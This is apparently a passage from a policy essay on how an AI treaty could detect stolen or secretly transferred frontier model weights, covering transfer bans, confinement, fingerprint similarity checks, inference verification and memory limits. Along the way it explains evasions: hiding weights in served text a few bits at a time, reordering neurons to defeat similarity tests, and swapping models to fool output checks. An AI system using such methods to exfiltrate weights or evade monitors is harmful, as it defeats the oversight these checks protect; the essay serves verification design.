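If inspectors under the MIRI draft proved that a party was running a stolen model, they would have little basis for charging it with a violation. The closest rule is the sentence in Article XIII about access to other people's models. To cover acquired models, the treaty would have to make holding one a breach and give the verifier a way to detect it.

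### Duties not to transfer weights and to report a theft

The legal half has good precedents in the transfer bans that Scher and colleagues quote. Article I of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty bans transfers to "any recipient whatsoever", and the ban on transferring blinding lasers covers "any State or non-State entity", which would include a company or an armed group. Under Article II of the nuclear treaty, states without nuclear weapons also promise not to receive any. The MIRI draft's own Article I, on developing and deploying superintelligence, does not cover transferring a finished frontier model.

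A clause on weights could combine these texts. It would bar parties from transferring a covered model's weights without telling the technical body, and from receiving or keeping weights they had neither trained nor obtained through a declared transfer. The ban on receiving matters more, because a theft involves no supplier to punish. The clause would have to exempt published weights, which anyone may lawfully hold. It would also have to cover fine-tuned and compressed copies, or a party could escape the rule by altering a single weight.

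The clause would reveal when allies share a model openly, since they would have to file a notice. By itself, it would detect very little else. Inspectors may notice that a state has given away a warhead because it has one fewer, but a developer that sends out a copy of its weights still has the original. The clause would help informants, though, if the drafters also protected whistleblowers who report possession of somebody else's model.

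Requiring notice of model transfers would cost little to administer. Governments that expect to share models with their allies would probably be the main objectors, especially if the treaty required approval instead of notice. Each member of the draft's Executive Council can veto the technical body's decisions, so under an approval rule China could block an American transfer to Britain.

Article IV of the MIRI draft requires a party that discovers a training run above the limits to halt it and report it to the technical body. A similar rule could require a party to report the theft of covered weights and supply a fingerprint of them, so that inspectors know what to look for. But a victim may not notice the theft, because copying the weights leaves the originals in place. Even a victim that knows may prefer to keep quiet, because a report would reveal that the model exists and perhaps how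 the victim's intelligence service learned of the theft.

### Keeping the weights in a few places

A victim is more likely to notice a theft if the weights are in only a few closely watched buildings, as Scher and Thiergart suggested. Parties would declare which sites held covered weights, and a copy found anywhere else would be a breach, regardless of who had trained the model. Moving a copy would require notice, much as moving chips does in the MIRI draft.

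The verifier would also have to monitor the data that leaves those buildings. A site that serves customers sends out text, and an intruder who controls its servers could hide the weights in that text, a few bits at a time, through the choice of words. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a defence in which the site logs every prompt and answer, together with the seed that fixed the model's random choices, and a separate server reruns a random sample. If nobody has tampered with the output, the rerun nearly always chooses the same token. At about 2% of positions, rounding noise could change the choice, and an intruder who wants to avoid detection can hide information only at those positions.

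In tests on open models with 3 to 30 billion weights, an intruder could use less than 0.5% of the traffic from the best-protected model. Rinberg and colleagues calculate that stealing a 1-terabyte model from a site with a terabyte of traffic a day would then take more than 200 days instead of about one. Busier sites would get less protection. With ten terabytes of traffic a day, the theft would take about 20 days at the same 0.5%, or ten if the thief first compressed the weights to half their size.

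False alarms could be a serious burden. The paper's abstract gives a false-alarm rate below 1%, while the body gives 0.01%. A service that produces a billion tokens a day would have up to ten million wrongly flagged tokens at the first rate and 100,000 at the second, so analysts would have to look for patterns among them instead of investigating each one. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) addresses the same problem with statistical tests meant to stay valid however long the monitoring runs.

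The method covers only one route. Rinberg and colleagues assume that nobody carries the weights out on a storage device, uploads them from a developer's laptop or reads them from a chip's power use, and that the log and the checking server are honest. Those assumptions are fair for a company trying to catch an intruder, but they fail when a government wants to secretly transfer its own model to an ally, because that government controls the building, the log and the server. To catch a willing supplier, the verifier would need its own equipment at the site.

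Confinement would also create problems for the people who use the models. It would limit cloud companies, which run copies in many regions for speed and backup. Allies and armed forces would have to rent access from a site abroad, and the host could cut them off. Confinement could not cover published weights or any copies taken before the treaty began.

### An origin check at every declared site

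A verifier could look for acquired models where they run by checking each model's origin. It would have to accept published weights as a valid origin, along with recorded training runs and declared transfers, or honest users of downloaded models would fail the check. The verifier can easily check an unaltered download by downloading the same file and comparing the hashes.

To account for models older than the treaty, each party could deposit fingerprints of every covered model it held on the day the treaty took effect. A party could then no longer pass off an unknown model as an old one. A party that had already stolen a model might deposit it as its own. If the victim had deposited it too, the match would show that one had copied the other, but establishing which would require training records.

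The check would detect a thief or secret recipient that used a declared site, but not one that used 16 permitted chips in an office.

Suppose that chips at a declared site log a hash that is on no list. The operator says the model is a published one that it has fine-tuned for the national tax office. The hash cannot settle the matter, since it would be just as unfamiliar if a thief had altered one number in a trillion. The verifier can measure similarity instead:

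similarity = (A · B) ÷ (‖A‖ × ‖B‖)

Here A and B are the two models' weights, each written as a vector, or long list of numbers. The numerator is the sum of each weight multiplied by its counterpart, and the denominator is the product of the two vectors' lengths. Identical models score 1, while separately trained models should score close to 0. Adding random noise of relative size r lowers the score only to about 1 ÷ √(1 + r²).

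| Change to the copied model | Same hash? | Similarity to the original |
|---|---|---|
| One weight altered | No | Almost exactly 1 |
| Noise of 1% added to every weight | No | 0.99995 |
| Rounding that shifts the weights by 10% | No | 0.995 |
| Neurons put in a different order | No | Close to 0, until the verifier restores the order |
| New model trained on the original's answers | No | Close to 0 |

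These scores come from the formula, not from experiments, and a treaty would need trials on real models before anyone chose a pass mark.

Before measuring similarity, the verifier would probably check whether the model on the chips has the same number of layers and the same vocabulary as the published model. A mismatch would cast doubt on the operator's claim that it fine-tuned the published model. If they match, the verifier would ask for the fine-tuning records and rerun parts of the process, starting from the published file. Reproducing the recorded results would be strong evidence, since anyone can confirm the starting point. An operator with good records would be cleared within days.

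If the records are missing, the verifier loads the model onto a trusted cluster and compares it with the published model and every deposited one. A similarity score of 0.998 against the published model would support the operator's account. A score of 0.01 against the published model and 0.997 against a rival's would be very hard to explain innocently. Low scores against every model would be inconclusive, because the operator might have trained the model itself, distilled it from another or disguised a stolen one.

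Reordering a model's neurons is an easy way to disguise it. For example, a tiny network might triple its input in one neuron, leave it unchanged in another, then multiply the results by 2 and 5 and add them. For an input x, the output is 2 × 3x + 5 × x = 11x. Swapping the two neurons changes the list of weights from (3, 1, 2, 5) to (1, 3, 5, 2) and lowers the similarity score to 0.67, but the output is still 11x. In a large model, the score could drop almost to zero without changing the answers. The verifier can undo the swap by pairing the neurons that resemble each other most, but this requires both models' full weights in one place.

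Few victims would hand over their model's weights. They could instead deposit a short summary, made by multiplying the weights by random numbers in a way that roughly preserves distances between models. The summary reveals little about the weights, but it no longer matches the stolen copy once a thief has reordered the copy's weights. The drafters would have to choose between a test that keeps the victim's model secret and one that is harder to fool.

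Honest operators would also sometimes fail the test. If declared sites ran 20,000 fine-tuned versions of published models and the test wrongly flagged one in a thousand, the verifier would have 20 innocent operators to investigate. If the test also caught one real thief, 20 of the 21 alarms would be false. A nuclear power should therefore have more evidence than a test score before it accuses another of theft.

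### Proof that the chips ran an approved model

Reordered weights still give the same answers, so the verifier can also test the answers. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, describe a method for checking that a given text came from a given model. A language model gives every possible next token a score. The software adds random noise, which it calculates from a seed, and picks the token with the highest total. A verifier with the same weights and seed can recalculate the totals and measure how far the operator's token fell short:

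margin = highest total − total for the operator's token

The margin is zero when the operator and the verifier choose the same token. In tests on three open models with 8 to 30 billion weights, an honest operator and the verifier did so more than 98% of the time. The verifier averages the margins over many tokens. About 300 tokens were enough to detect almost perfectly a model whose weights the operator had secretly rounded to 4 bits, and subtler changes took a few thousand. When the honest operator used several types of computer, the method sometimes missed the smallest changes on the 30-billion-weight model.

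Verification takes little compute because the verifier processes a finished text in one pass, which is typically three to five times faster than generating it, and needs to check only a sample. Operators would have to share their seeds and sampling software but would not need new hardware.

Karvonen and colleagues mainly tested rounding, wrong seeds, wrong temperatures (a setting for how random the choices are) and software bugs. These tests did not include a swapped or fine-tuned model. A completely different model should be easier to catch than a rounded one, since it would choose different tokens much more often. A lightly fine-tuned copy could be harder to catch. The verifier also needs the weights of the model it is checking for, so it would need the victim's weights to search for a stolen model.

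They also describe a more sensitive version, which records compressed snapshots of the model's internal calculations and needs only two tokens to detect 4-bit rounding. This version is much less suitable for a treaty, because an operator could generate text with an undeclared model, then run it through the declared model and record valid snapshots. A company that cheats to save money would gain nothing from this, since it would have to pay to run both models, but a state with a stolen model would be willing to pay.

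Even the version that checks tokens covers only logged text, so the verifier would still need compute accounting or complete traffic records to catch a party using the stolen model for unlogged work.

Barnett cites both these papers on ways to control inference, along with 2025 work by Sharma and colleagues on constitutional classifiers, which are filters that a developer puts around its own model to block harmful requests. The classifiers were tested on how well they resist attempts to bypass them. They don't show which model a chip is running, and a thief would leave them out.

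The token check, combined with a list of who may run which model, would detect a party that ran a stolen model at a declared site under an approved name. Users of open models would have good reason to object to the list, because they constantly produce new fine-tuned versions and each would need an entry. One solution is to approve any model that the origin check traces to published weights, without judging the changes.

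Privacy is a harder problem, because the verifier has to read users' prompts and the model's answers. It could send its own test questions instead and set the temperature to zero, which makes the model always choose its top-scoring token and removes the need for a shared seed. But without seeing real traffic, the verifier cannot rule out an evasion that Karvonen and colleagues point out, in which a dishonest operator could use the right model for requests of that kind and another for everything else.

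### A lower memory limit for unmonitored chips

These checks apply only to chips at declared sites. The drafters could cover more chips by lowering the memory limit for unmonitored sets of chips.

The first version of the MIRI draft limited only the speed of unmonitored sets of chips. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, showed that a party could stay under that limit with 50 older A100 chips, which together have 4,000 gigabytes of memory, and link many such sets over the internet to train a large model. Rahman therefore proposed the 1,280-gigabyte memory limit that the draft now includes. In simulation, this limit reduces the largest model that fits at one unregistered site from about 240 billion weights to 91 billion, and the party needs about five times as many sites to train a model of equal quality. Rahman puts the extra cost of a 10²⁵ FLOP run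 at roughly 50%, while MIRI's earlier summary says the cost "nearly doubles". Both figures are long extrapolations from experiments with at most 16 linked copies of a model.

The amendment was about training, but it also affects acquirers. Under the old rule, an unregistered set of chips could hold a stolen model of nearly 4 terabytes. The new limit cuts that to 1.28 terabytes.

To exclude a 1-terabyte model like the top open ones, the drafters would have to set the memory limit below 1,000 gigabytes, or at 12 H100s. But if each weight takes up one byte, a party could round the weights to half a byte and fit the model into 500 gigabytes, with some loss of quality. The limit would then have to be around 480 gigabytes, which is six H100s or two of NVIDIA's newer GB200 chips.

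Lowering the limit would quickly increase the burden. Rahman defends the present limit partly because it spares research workstations and standard eight-chip servers with 640 gigabytes. At 480 gigabytes, all of those servers would have to move to declared sites, including those in universities and hospitals, which have little to do with frontier AI. Inspectors would also struggle to find any that were not moved.

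An acquirer could still break the rule by splitting the model between two permitted sets. By the earlier arithmetic for a model in two halves, running it at 100 tokens a second would need a connection of about 26 megabits a second. Rahman cites figures that put the average American upload speed at 57 megabits a second. Rahman thinks inspectors could not detect distributed training from traffic of this volume, and a split model would be no easier to detect.

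Lowering the memory limit would mostly reveal cautious acquirers, who would move their chips to a declared site rather than break the rule. Inspectors would still need to check where the model came from, because the limit only helps them identify chips.

### Whether states would accept the checks

The strongest political objection is that no government will let a rival watch everything its AI systems do. Barnett thinks world leaders are unlikely to accept even the existing proposals today, though they might if they saw no other way to avoid a catastrophe.

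The objection is much stronger against some of these changes than others. A transfer clause involves no monitoring. An origin check has to identify the weights but doesn't require anyone's prompts, so a government could accept it and still refuse to let inspectors read its citizens' conversations. Checks on answers do require the text, but a treaty could reserve them for sites where the origin check had raised suspicion. That would miss a party that had faked its logged hashes, but it would expose far fewer people to surveillance.

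Military sites are the hardest case. Barnett warns that states may refuse to include the chips in sensitive military data centers, and that even an honest state would have to convince its rivals that it was hiding nothing there. Barnett suggests satellite images, power analysis and supply records as less intrusive substitutes. These can help count chips but cannot identify a model.

An audit room inside a military base could be used to compare model fingerprints and report only whether each model had an approved origin. Even that answer would be sensitive, because a "no" might reveal a secret national project rather than a theft. Many governments would refuse, and exempting military sites would be the easiest way to get their signatures. An intelligence service could then run a stolen model on a military base without an origin check, even though civilian agencies' models would still be checked.
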